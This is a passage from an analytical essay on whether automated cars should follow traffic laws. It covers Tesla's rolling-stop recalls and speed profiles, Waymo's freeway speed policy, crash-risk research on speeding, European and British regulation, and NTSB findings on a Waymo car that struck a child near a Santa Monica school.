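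There is a better case for conditional rolling stops than Musk's. Most people already roll through stop signs, often faster than a Tesla would have and without checking seven conditions first. A car with cameras on every side can watch all directions at once. A car that halts where the driver behind expects a roll may get hit from behind, and that risk should count against stopping under Hand's formula. Stokes and colleagues, in a 2000 study quoted in the Arizona roundup, found that most crashes at rural two-way stops seemed to come from drivers misjudging traffic on the main road rather than disregarding the sign. If rolling is as safe as a full stop, stopping wastes time and energy.

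The most convincing reply is that a full stop allows more time to correct mistakes in detection. A driver who misjudges traffic might have judged it better with two more seconds to look, so Stokes's finding is a weak argument against stopping. A full stop also gives a self-driving car's cameras more time to pick up a cyclist they missed on the approach, and it protects people even when the software has wrongly classified the junction as empty. The seven conditions offer no such protection, because they rely on the same cameras. A roll does not become safe because most drivers do it, any more than leaving radios off tugs was prudent because most owners did.

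If a junction is safe enough to roll through, the local authority can replace its stop signs with yield signs, which lets every driver save the two seconds lawfully. D'Amato and colleagues recommend this approach, telling developers to take pointless rules to regulators.

Little of this arithmetic would matter in court. If a Tesla had rolled through an all-way stop in California and hit a crossing cyclist, breaking the stop-sign law would raise a presumption of negligence, as long as the roll had helped to cause the cyclist's injuries. A saving of 1.1 cents would not excuse the violation, because the legislature has already decided whether stopping is worth the trouble, and negligence per se largely takes that question away from the jury. The driver would have a better chance arguing about causation, for example that the collision would have happened even after a full stop.

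Hand's formula fits the federal defect test better, because it is hard to call a risk unreasonable without some idea of how large it is and what people gain by taking it. That makes it more disappointing that the recall documents give no estimate.

### Stop signs after the recall

Stop signs remained an issue after the 2022 update removed the rolling-stop function. In January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall Full Self-Driving (Beta) again over four kinds of manoeuvre, and the following month Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes the problem at stop signs as the "perceived duration" of the car's halt, particularly when no one else was at the intersection. PBS's *Regulators force Tesla to recall 363,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles* reports that, according to NHTSA, the system could fail to come to a complete stop.

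This time the law was part of the stated defect. Tesla wrote that the manoeuvres could break "local traffic laws or customs" and so make a crash more likely unless the driver stepped in. The mention of customs is odd, because drivers customarily roll through empty stop signs. Tesla carried out the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". In its *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, Tesla promises a slowdown before stop signs that feels "more perceptible and natural", but does not commit to a longer halt.

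By August 2023 Tesla was moving from hand-written rules to imitation. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live demonstration of version 12, which had learned from videos of Teslas on the road. Musk said it contained no code for stopping at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection the car slowed without stopping and drove over the painted stop marking.

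Elluswamy's figure is lower than almost all the roadside counts, possibly because it measures something different. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports it as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs, which would exclude someone who stops at nine signs in ten. Either way, Tesla could not rely on ordinary driving to teach the car to stop completely, and had to teach it deliberately.

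Some owners now complain of the opposite fault. One complaint in *2026 Tesla Model Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems* describes a car that halts at the sign, creeps forward, and may stop several more times before it goes. The owner, from Pennsylvania, says that drivers behind have nearly hit the car many times. The owner would prefer one full stop further on, at the edge of the road, where the view is clear. But where there is a painted line, the law generally requires the car to stop there first, and a careful driver at the junction with the hedge would then creep forward from the line. One owner's account can't establish how common the near misses are, but it suggests that a car can be lawful and careful at a stop sign and still surprise the people behind it.

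NHTSA opened a wider investigation of traffic violations in October 2025, but the reports behind it mostly concern red lights and wrong-way driving. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. A car that runs a stop sign may have missed the sign altogether, which is a different failure from slowing to walking pace and continuing because it detects nobody there.

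## Keeping up with speeding traffic

Speeding is almost as routine as rolling through stop signs. Over ten days in May 2023, Waymo's robotaxis recorded more than a million speeds of other vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023), drivers exceeded the limit 27% to 47% of the time, depending on the road's limit, and 7% to 21% of the time they were more than 5 mph above it. On a freeway with a 65 mph limit and traffic at 75, an automated car has to either speed too or let the other cars pass it. Many drivers and some engineers think keeping to the limit there is more dangerous than speeding, whereas stopping at an empty junction takes a few seconds and endangers nobody.

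### Speed limits and slow driving in law

The Uniform Vehicle Code's basic speed law requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable and prudent. It applies even below the posted limit, so driving 60 mph in thick fog on a 65 mph road can be an offence. An absolute limit, such as California's 65 mph on most freeways, makes any higher speed unlawful whatever the conditions. California's 25 mph limit on residential streets is only prima facie, which means that a driver who exceeds it can avoid conviction by proving that the speed was reasonable at the time.

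Most codes also ban driving so slowly that the car impedes the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, but California and the Uniform Vehicle Code both make an exception for drivers who go slowly to comply with the law. A car doing 65 in a 65 zone therefore does not violate this ban, even if every other car is doing 75. California does require traffic that is slower than normal to keep to the right-hand lane, so a car obeying the limit should stay in that lane when other traffic is speeding.

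In 2015, a police officer in Mountain View stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic backing up behind it (Fortune, 2015). He asked the operators how the car chose its speed and told them about the rule against impeding traffic. The police said afterwards that the speed was lawful.

Keeping up with other speeding cars is no defence to a ticket under an absolute speed limit. D'Amato and colleagues count absolute limits among the rules that bind except in an emergency. Under a prima facie limit, a driver can use the speed of other cars as evidence that their own speed was reasonable. In a suit for damages, other cars' speed is evidence of custom, but the doctrine of negligence per se still applies.

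The most promising excuse is that obeying the law carried a greater risk of harm than disobeying it, as in *Tedla*. A driver who relied on this excuse would have to prove that driving 65 mph in the right-hand lane was more dangerous than driving 75 with the flow of traffic. Researchers have argued about that factual claim for sixty years.

### How Google, Waymo and Tesla set the speed

In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, told a Reuters reporter during a test drive that the cars mostly stayed within the speed limit but could exceed it by up to 10 mph when traffic conditions warranted it. He explained that going much slower than surrounding cars could be dangerous (ITS International, *Google's self-driving cars can 'exceed the speed limit to aid safety'*, 2014). Britain's transport department replied that speed limits would still apply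 to driverless cars (Road Safety GB, *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, 2014). The Road Safety GB headline overstates what Dolgov said, since the extra speed depended on the traffic.

The project became Waymo, Dolgov became its co-chief executive, and the policy changed. By 2023, Waymo said it designed its cars to follow speed limits. When it opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, it said the cars would keep up with traffic, but only up to the limit (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* adds that the cars may exceed the limit by a few mph in extraordinary circumstances. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) points out that the cars could drive much slower than the traffic around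 them.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets in November 2026, after California restricted them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites repeated incursions into construction zones and an attempt to pass a police traffic break as the reasons. Neither has much to do with driving at the speed limit among faster cars.

Tesla's driver-assistance system for years let the driver choose a margin over the speed limit. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. The recall covered stop signs, and its report listed four manoeuvres, one of which was adjusting speed where the limit changes, based on the signs the car detected and the driver's margin. NHTSA was concerned that the car might respond too little to a new limit, or not take enough account of the driver having set the speed above it. The regulator treated a poor response to speed limits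 as a safety defect, but the recall still let drivers set a margin over the limit.

In October 2025, version 14 of the software replaced the margin with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The car now picks its speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, according to Tesla's release notes, quoted by The Autopian. A columnist who tried the profiles found that only Sloth kept to the limit and Standard went roughly 5 to 10 mph over (Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*). NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max and said the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

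Before version 14, the driver chose how far to exceed the speed limit and took the blame for it. The driver still takes the blame, even though Tesla now chooses the margin within a profile. Owners have asked for the old setting back, but Ashok Elluswamy has refused, calling a user-set margin an anti-pattern, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026).

| System | Who sets the speed | How far above the limit |
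|---|---|---|
| Google's test cars, 2014 | Google | Up to 10 mph, if traffic was faster |
| Waymo on freeways, from 2025 | Waymo | Not normally; a few mph in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tesla in the US, before version 14 | The driver, by a margin | Whatever margin the driver chose |
| Tesla in the US, version 14 | Tesla, within the driver's profile | About 5 to 10 mph in Standard, in one test |
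| Tesla in Europe, from November 2026 | The driver, by a margin | Up to 10% |

### Tesla's case for speeding in Europe

European regulators have had to decide openly whether a car may speed. EU law lets a carmaker apply for approval of technology that does not fit existing rules. In its application, *Article 39*, Tesla asks for its system to be allowed, in certain cases, to exceed the speed limit it has detected so that it can drive at an appropriate speed for the traffic.

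The evidence is a study of Tesla's own European test fleet. Researchers randomly sampled 708 moments when a car was exceeding the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction, ahead or behind. They dropped the slowest cases and compared the car's speed with the median speed of the vehicles around it. In 668 of the remaining 680 cases (98%), the Tesla was at or below that median.

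The study shows that the system follows traffic without leading it, but not whether following is safe, since it counts no crashes or near misses. Tesla also presents the function as a correction for wrongly detected limits, which would be a good reason to watch other cars. If the software detects a limit of 50 km/h and everyone is doing 80, it may well have misread a sign. But the study doesn't compare the detected limit with the true one, so it cannot distinguish a misread sign from a correctly read one that everybody is ignoring.

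Governments disagreed about the request. Sweden's transport administration wrote in April 2026 that the EU should refuse approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed (Claims Journal, 2026). Estonia approved the system despite its worries about speeding because the driver remains responsible, and Denmark's road authority also put the duty to obey limits on the driver (Claims Journal, 2026). *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found in September that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels. The European Transport Safety Council argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the margin breached both sets of rules.

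Germany proposed the compromise, and in September its transport ministry and Tesla agreed on speeds up to 10% over the limit. The ministry conceded that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). The Dutch regulator, the first to approve the system, then approved cutting the maximum margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). An EU committee is due to consider the system on December 15 (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

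Waymo's braking example assumes a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and hard braking at 0.6 g. A car at 30 mph then stops in 86 feet, just short of an object in the road, while a car at 35 mph hits the object at nearly 21 mph. Under the same assumptions in a 30 km/h zone, suppose a car at the limit would stop just short of an object. A car at 33 km/h, the new maximum, would hit it at about 17 km/h, and one at 45 km/h, which the old margin allowed, would hit it at about 41 km/h.

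### Is the slower car more dangerous?

Dolgov's argument goes back to a 1964 government report. David Solomon, of the US Bureau of Public Roads, compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with those of some 290,000 drivers on the same 600 miles of rural highway. He found that drivers close to the average speed or slightly above it had the fewest crashes per mile, and that the rate rose steeply for much slower or much faster drivers. Read literally, this U-shaped curve means that a car doing 65 mph among cars doing 75 would be safer if it sped up.

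The slow side of the U has two serious flaws. First, a car hit from behind while braking to turn into a driveway is counted as a slow vehicle, though its driver may have been keeping up with traffic until then. When researchers at the Research Triangle Institute removed turning vehicles from a similar study around 1970, the extra risk for slow cars shrank sharply. Second, Solomon took the crash speeds from accident reports, where they are often guesses. Errors in these speeds place some crashes at very low or very high speeds, which few drivers travel at. Dividing the misplaced crashes by so little traffic produces high crash rates at both ends, even if speed makes no difference.

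Later researchers in Adelaide avoided most of this by using a case-control design. In a 1997 study, Craig Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in casualty crashes in 60 km/h zones. They compared each with four cars that passed the same place in the same direction, at the same time of day and day of the week. They left out cars that had slowed to turn. The risk of a casualty crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and cars going slower than 60 had no significant extra risk. In a 2001 rural study, they found that a car going 10 km/h faster than average had more than twice the risk, and one going 20 km/h faster had nearly six times the risk. Slow driving did not raise the risk there either.

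These studies are much better than Solomon's, but they are small, and few of the roads resemble an American freeway. They also assign each crash only to the cars that were in it. If a driver takes a risk to overtake a slow car and hits a third vehicle, the slow car never appears in the data.

A slow car does get overtaken more. Ezra Hauer showed in 1971 that the number of overtakings a car is involved in also follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at the median speed. If traffic at 75 mph has 20 vehicles per mile in one direction, a car at 65 mph gets overtaken 200 times an hour, or about three times per mile. At 70 mph, that falls to about 1.4 times per mile. Each overtaking is a small opportunity for a mistake, so the mechanism Dolgov had in mind is real. The Adelaide results suggest that the benefits of going slower usually outweigh this risk.

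Gary Davis pointed out in 2002 that roads with a wider spread of speeds can have more crashes even if going slower is always safer for each car. For example, if a car's risk is 1 at 60 km/h and doubles with every extra 5 km/h, two cars at 60 have an average risk of 1. If one slows to 55 and the other speeds up to 65, their risks become 0.5 and 2, and the average rises to 1.25, even though the slower car is now safer. The economist Charles Lave argued in 1985 that American states with a wider spread of speeds had more deaths, while average speed mattered little. Such a pattern does not prove the common saying that "variance kills", meaning that differences in speed cause crashes and speed itself does not.

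Some states give lorries a lower speed limit than cars. California, for example, limits heavy lorries to 55 mph on freeways where cars may go 65. A 2005 study for the Federal Highway Administration by Nicholas Garber and colleagues compared rural interstates that had separate limits with those that had a single limit, and found no consistent difference in safety. This is decent evidence that a stream of vehicles going 10 mph slower does not cause many extra crashes. But drivers may not expect a car to be slow, as they do a lorry.

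There is little direct evidence from automated cars. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, calls a car at 65 mph in 75–80 mph traffic a "rolling obstacle" and cites Solomon, but it includes no crash data from Waymo. On the other side, Waymo estimates that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That is strong evidence about the whole system, including its sensors and constant attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping to the limit or the risk of freeway driving among faster cars. Measuring that effect would require crash rates for the same software on the same freeways with the speed cap on and off, and nobody has published them.

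### What 5 mph costs and saves

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson studied what happens when the average speed of all the traffic on a road changes. His power model is

crashes after = crashes before × (new mean speed / old mean speed)^k,

where the exponent k is 4 for fatal crashes and 2 for crashes with any injury. If the mean rises from 65 to 70 mph, the ratio is 1.077, and its fourth power is 1.345. Fatal crashes go up by about 34%. Over 10 miles, each driver saves about 40 seconds.

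Rune Elvik re-estimated the exponents in 2009 from a larger set of studies, with separate values for different roads.

| Type of crash | Exponent | Increase from 65 to 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, Nilsson | 4 | 34% |
| Fatal on rural roads and freeways, Elvik | 4.1 | 36% |
| Any injury, Nilsson | 2 | 16% |
| Any injury on rural roads and freeways, Elvik | 1.6 | 13% |

Elvik's 95% interval for the fatal-crash exponent on those roads is 2.9 to 5.3, which corresponds to an increase of 24% to 48%. His exponent for urban and residential streets is only 2.6, but 5 mph is a bigger proportional change at lower speeds, so going from 30 to 35 mph would still raise fatal crashes by about half.

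The model describes whole traffic streams, so it does not show that one car doing 70 among others doing 70 has a 34% higher risk of a fatal crash than it would at 65, where it would also be slower than the cars around it. The model is more relevant to a developer with a large fleet. If a tenth of the cars on a freeway do 65 instead of 70, the mean speed falls by half a mile per hour, and the model predicts nearly 3% fewer fatal crashes. That prediction assumes that the wider spread of speeds does not itself add to the risk.

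On a freeway with 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, raising the mean speed from 65 to 70 mph costs about as much in fatal crashes as it saves in time. This counts each fatal crash as a loss of $13 million and values time at $20 an hour, as in the stop-sign examples. For every 100 million miles, the higher speed adds about $2.2 million in fatal crashes and saves about 110,000 hours, worth $2.2 million. Adding injuries, damage and fuel would favour the lower speed, but a higher value for time or a safer road could favour the higher one.

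Whether a car should skip a stop sign rarely depends on the exact value placed on a life or an hour. When a decision does depend on those values, there is a good case for leaving it to a legislature, which answers to everyone on the road, rather than to a developer, which answers mainly to its customers.

### What people want from the car

A developer that trained a car towards its customers' preferences would first have to find out what they are. In a small simulator study published in 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested the usual assumption that people want a car that drives as they do. Participants drove in one session and, in a later one, experienced several automated styles, including a replay of their own driving, without being told which was which. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, though they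 often misidentified it.

This complicates imitation learning, because a model that faithfully copied these drivers would be more aggressive than they wanted. If a developer simply asked them how the car should drive, they might still say it should drive like them.

Other studies mostly point the same way. In a survey that Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian published in 2021, people generally wanted a self-driving car to be less aggressive than they were. But Franziska Hartwich and colleagues found in a 2018 simulator study that older drivers, who drove more slowly themselves, preferred the faster style of younger ones. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reported that about half of drivers would accept technology that prevented speeding or made it harder. But people who approve of restraint in a survey may still speed. The institute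 found in 2021 that drivers on major highways were 24% more likely to exceed the limit with adaptive cruise control or a similar system switched on.

Comments from actual users lean towards faster driving. A passenger on one of Waymo's first freeway rides in Los Angeles gave the ride a B-plus and wished the car could exceed the speed limit (FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). A Tesla owner writing for Electrek in July 2026 said that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while traffic flows at 60. These users chose to try the technology, and people who dislike fast driving may have stayed away.

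None of this research settles how the car should treat speed limits. "Defensive" driving covers following distance, braking and cornering as well as speed, and a car can drive gently at 8 mph over the limit. Simulator passengers face no risk of a crash or a ticket, and they don't need to arrive anywhere on time. The studies ask the person in the car, but pedestrians have at least as much reason to care about its speed.

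### Following the flow or keeping to the limit

Apart from the reduction in overtaking, the best argument for following the flow is that an owner who gets annoyed enough with a car that keeps to the limit will switch the system off and drive at 75 himself, perhaps less attentively. This applies to driver assistance, where the owner can take over at any moment. The argument is much weaker for a robotaxi, because an impatient passenger can only book a human driver next time.

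Keeping strictly to the posted limit, which doesn't change with the traffic, prevents self-driving cars from copying one another's speeding, a risk that grows with the size of the fleet. A car that matches its neighbours' speed relies on them having some independent reason for it. When half of them run the same software, the cars are largely following one another, and the extra speed of the few remaining fast drivers can spread through the rest.

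Fleets that obey speed limits would also give lawmakers direct control of their speed, the advantage that D'Amato and colleagues see in strict compliance generally. If a city lowers a street's limit from 30 to 25 mph today, many drivers barely slow down, and the city has to follow up with police, cameras or speed humps. A fleet that obeys the limit would slow down as soon as its maps showed the new one.

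Legislators and engineers set many existing limits knowing that people would exceed them. American engineers have traditionally started from the speed that 85% of drivers stay below, and local political pressure often lowers the posted limit. Where officials post 65 mph and expect 72, a car driving at 65 is going more slowly than they intended. The remedy is for officials to post the speed they want, and the arrival of cars that obey the posted limit is a good occasion to do so.

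Germany's 10% margin falls short of that. It is at least a public decision that specifies a number, which American drivers don't get from a profile called Standard. But it changes only what the car may do, not the speed limit, so a driver who uses the full margin can still be fined.

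## The careful and competent driver test and a collision near a school

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures self-driving cars against careful and competent human drivers, regardless of how the traffic around them behaves. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law, and the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the legal benchmark for human driving. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious.

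The careful and competent driver closely resembles the reasonable person of negligence law. The standard is just as objective, so a developer could hardly defend itself by arguing that its software was new.

### What the Act requires

The government must authorise a car before it can drive itself on British roads with nobody monitoring it. The car must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so authorisation doesn't require perfect obedience. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

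The Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the transport secretary must write. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the cars than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft, published on 17 June 2026. The department's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gives 9 September as the deadline for public comments. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the government intends to put a final version before Parliament in 2027.

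The first of the draft's ten principles is that self-driving cars should follow traffic laws, including speed limits, and the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road. Under other principles, they should predict hazards, adapt their driving to the road and weather, behave predictably and take particular care around vulnerable people such as children. The draft includes both the traffic code and reasonable care but, unlike a rulebook, doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict.

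Under the tenth principle, any data on human driving that a developer relies on to show that its car is safe should come from comparable places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A developer could not defend a car's speed by showing that it matched the average driver's. On roads where most people speed, it will take some work to find enough law-abiding drivers.

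Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against one, partly because British trials are too small to produce the evidence. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rolling stops, a fleet would have to drive about 576 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. The British rate also includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so it would take even more miles to prove that a fleet matches a careful driver.

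### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform. In their first consultation, in 2018, the commissions asked when an automated car should be allowed to do three things that human drivers do:

- mount the pavement, for instance to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving
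- exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that the police usually allow
- edge through pedestrians, so that anyone who does not move faces some chance of injury.

Respondents disagreed about all three. Mounting the pavement had more support in an emergency than as a way to keep traffic moving. Supporters of a speed tolerance argued that a car sometimes needs a little extra speed to finish overtaking, or that it should not brake sharply the moment the limit drops. Opponents saw no reason for a machine to break a limit that it knows. Many people objected to edging forward because it would mean programming in some chance of injuring a pedestrian. But if a crowd has learned that a car will always give way, the car may never get past.

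The commissions concluded that nobody could write a digital Highway Code with every exception worked out in advance. Rather than turn these answers into three new rules, they called for a forum where regulators, developers and other interested groups could discuss how road rules should apply to automated cars. This is sensible, but it postpones decisions that developers still have to make, such as what the car should do when an ambulance comes up behind it in a narrow street.

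The 2024 Act only partly settles this. Its phrase "an acceptably low risk" of an infraction naturally describes mistakes, such as misreading one speed sign in ten thousand, but the commissions were asking about deliberate breaches, which a developer programs in and a whole fleet repeats. The draft principles lean towards strictness on speed, since they list speed limits among the rules to obey and mention no tolerance. They do not say whether the car may mount the kerb to let an ambulance pass.

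### The German and UN rules

German law is more explicit. The Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas, requires the car to obey the traffic rules by itself. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must stop safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery truck with no lawful way round must stop and get the supervisor's approval before driving around it.

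A separate provision covers emergencies. It requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not choose between people by their personal characteristics. Parliament turned part of the ethics commission's 2017 guidelines into law with these rules. The statute separates danger from inconvenience, much as the Ford and Stanford principles do.

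Many countries, including Britain and Germany, apply vehicle standards set by the United Nations. One of these, Regulation 157, has been in force since 2021 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A draft UN regulation for automated driving systems in general would require them to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is almost identical to the British phrase. When the Department for Transport published its own draft in June 2026, it expected the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

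### Turning the careful driver into numbers

Engineers can't test a car against the phrase "careful and competent driver", so Regulation 157's guidance supplies a reference driver, a modelled human whose performance is the benchmark for deciding whether a collision was preventable. The main danger it deals with is another car cutting in from the next lane.

| What the model driver does | Value |
|---|---|
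| Notices the other car once it has strayed from the middle of its lane by | 0.375 m |
| Judges the risk for | 0.4 s |
| Takes a further delay before the brakes act of | 0.75 s |
| Builds up to full braking over | 0.6 s |
| Brakes at up to | 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and a car doing 70 starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. The model driver gets 9.6 metres closer before the brakes act, another 4.5 while the braking builds up and 2.4 more before the speeds match, about 16.5 metres in all. If the gap is larger than that when the other car begins to stray, the model driver avoids the collision and the automated car must avoid it too. If the gap is smaller, the model driver crashes, so the regulation treats the collision as one a careful person could not have prevented.

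Changing any value in the table shifts that boundary. If the delay were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, the model driver would need only 14.5 metres, and more collisions would count as preventable under the regulation. The guidance has since added a second model, from the European Commission's research centre, which slows down earlier when a situation starts to look risky.

Waymo built its own reference driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". Slides by Waymo's Trent Victor describe a driver who never looks away from the danger, with response times fitted to those of real people who were sober and watching the road. In the framework that Engström and other Waymo researchers published in 2022, the response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that the situation is not what the driver expected. That happens almost at once when someone bolts into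 the road, but gradually when a car drifts out of its lane.

The NIEON model represents a better driver than most of us, because nobody drives with such unbroken attention. In 2022 Waymo reported testing its software and the model on reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes, each in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and the software avoided 12 (75%). The comparison shows that the software was competitive with an attentive human, but 16 crashes are too few to show how much better it was.

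### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the federal crash investigators at the NTSB, describes the sequence. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north past five cars queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth car, went round the front of it and ran into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV.

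The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, on the far side from the queue, so she had almost got across. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the software probably spared her a worse injury.

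The estimate is plausible. If the girl comes into view at the same distance for both drivers and both brake at 7.6 metres per second squared, starting to brake a little over a quarter of a second earlier accounts for the difference between 14 mph and 6 mph. A computer can easily react that much faster than a person. But the estimate is hard to check, because Waymo's account does not give the girl's distance when she came into view or the model driver's response time. Peer reviewers had examined the model, but they can't have examined how Waymo applied it to a crash that had happened only days before.

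### Was 17 mph a careful speed?

Waymo's comparison starts at the moment the girl appeared and assumes the human driver was also going 17 mph. The regulator, NHTSA, starts earlier, asking in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

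The car was well within the speed limit where it hit her. According to the NTSB, that limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A car doing 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary findings do not include the car's speed inside the school zone, so they do not establish whether it broke the 15 mph limit.

A calculation shows how much approach speed matters. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead, and the driver takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared. The delay and full braking rate come from Regulation 157, but the calculation leaves out the time for judging the risk and building up the braking. The 8 metres is an illustration, not a measurement from Santa Monica.

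| Approach speed | Travelled before braking | Needed to stop | What happens at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.4 m | 4.7 m | The car has already stopped |
| 15 mph | 5.0 m | 8.0 m | The car just stops in time |
| 17 mph | 5.7 m | 9.5 m | It hits the child at about 11 mph |
| 20 mph | 6.7 m | 12.0 m | It hits the child at about 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 8.4 m | 16.6 m | It hits the child at 25 mph, before braking |

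An attentive driver who keeps to the 25 mph limit hits the child at full speed. One who slows to 10 mph stops with more than 3 metres to spare. At 15 mph, the driver narrowly avoids her, but would hit her at about 9 mph if she appeared a metre closer. With a reference model that takes the approach speed as given, we can compare reactions at any of these speeds, but we cannot determine which speed was reasonable.

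Courts do consider the approach speed. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case, a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car doing about 50 mph, where the limit was 60. The trial judge still found the driver negligent because he had not slowed down in case a child stepped out. The UK Supreme Court, by three votes to two, held him and the girl equally responsible. California's standard jury instructions also require adults to anticipate how children ordinarily behave and to take more care around them than around other adults.

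Waymo has a reasonable case. The car was 8 mph under the limit, and a driver can't crawl past every parked car in a city. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to police, preliminary information showed the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard who was on duty. But a nine-year-old's mistake would be unlikely to decide a civil claim, because the risk of children running out from between cars is the reason to drive slowly past a school.

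I think a careful parent on the school run would drive slower than 17 mph beside a queue of cars with children getting out, though the street may have looked calmer than it sounds.

Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added about nine seconds to the trip. At the $20 an hour used in earlier examples, that delay costs 5 cents, and this trip had no passenger to delay. By Hand's formula, the lower speed is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $1 million injury by more than about one in twenty million.

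Waymo could strengthen its comparison by measuring how fast attentive drivers pass that school at half past eight and starting the model driver at that speed. If they also drive at 17 mph, the 14 mph estimate is a fair benchmark for the whole encounter. If they drive at 10 mph, the model driver would probably have stopped.

By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the collision. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

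### An average driver or a good one
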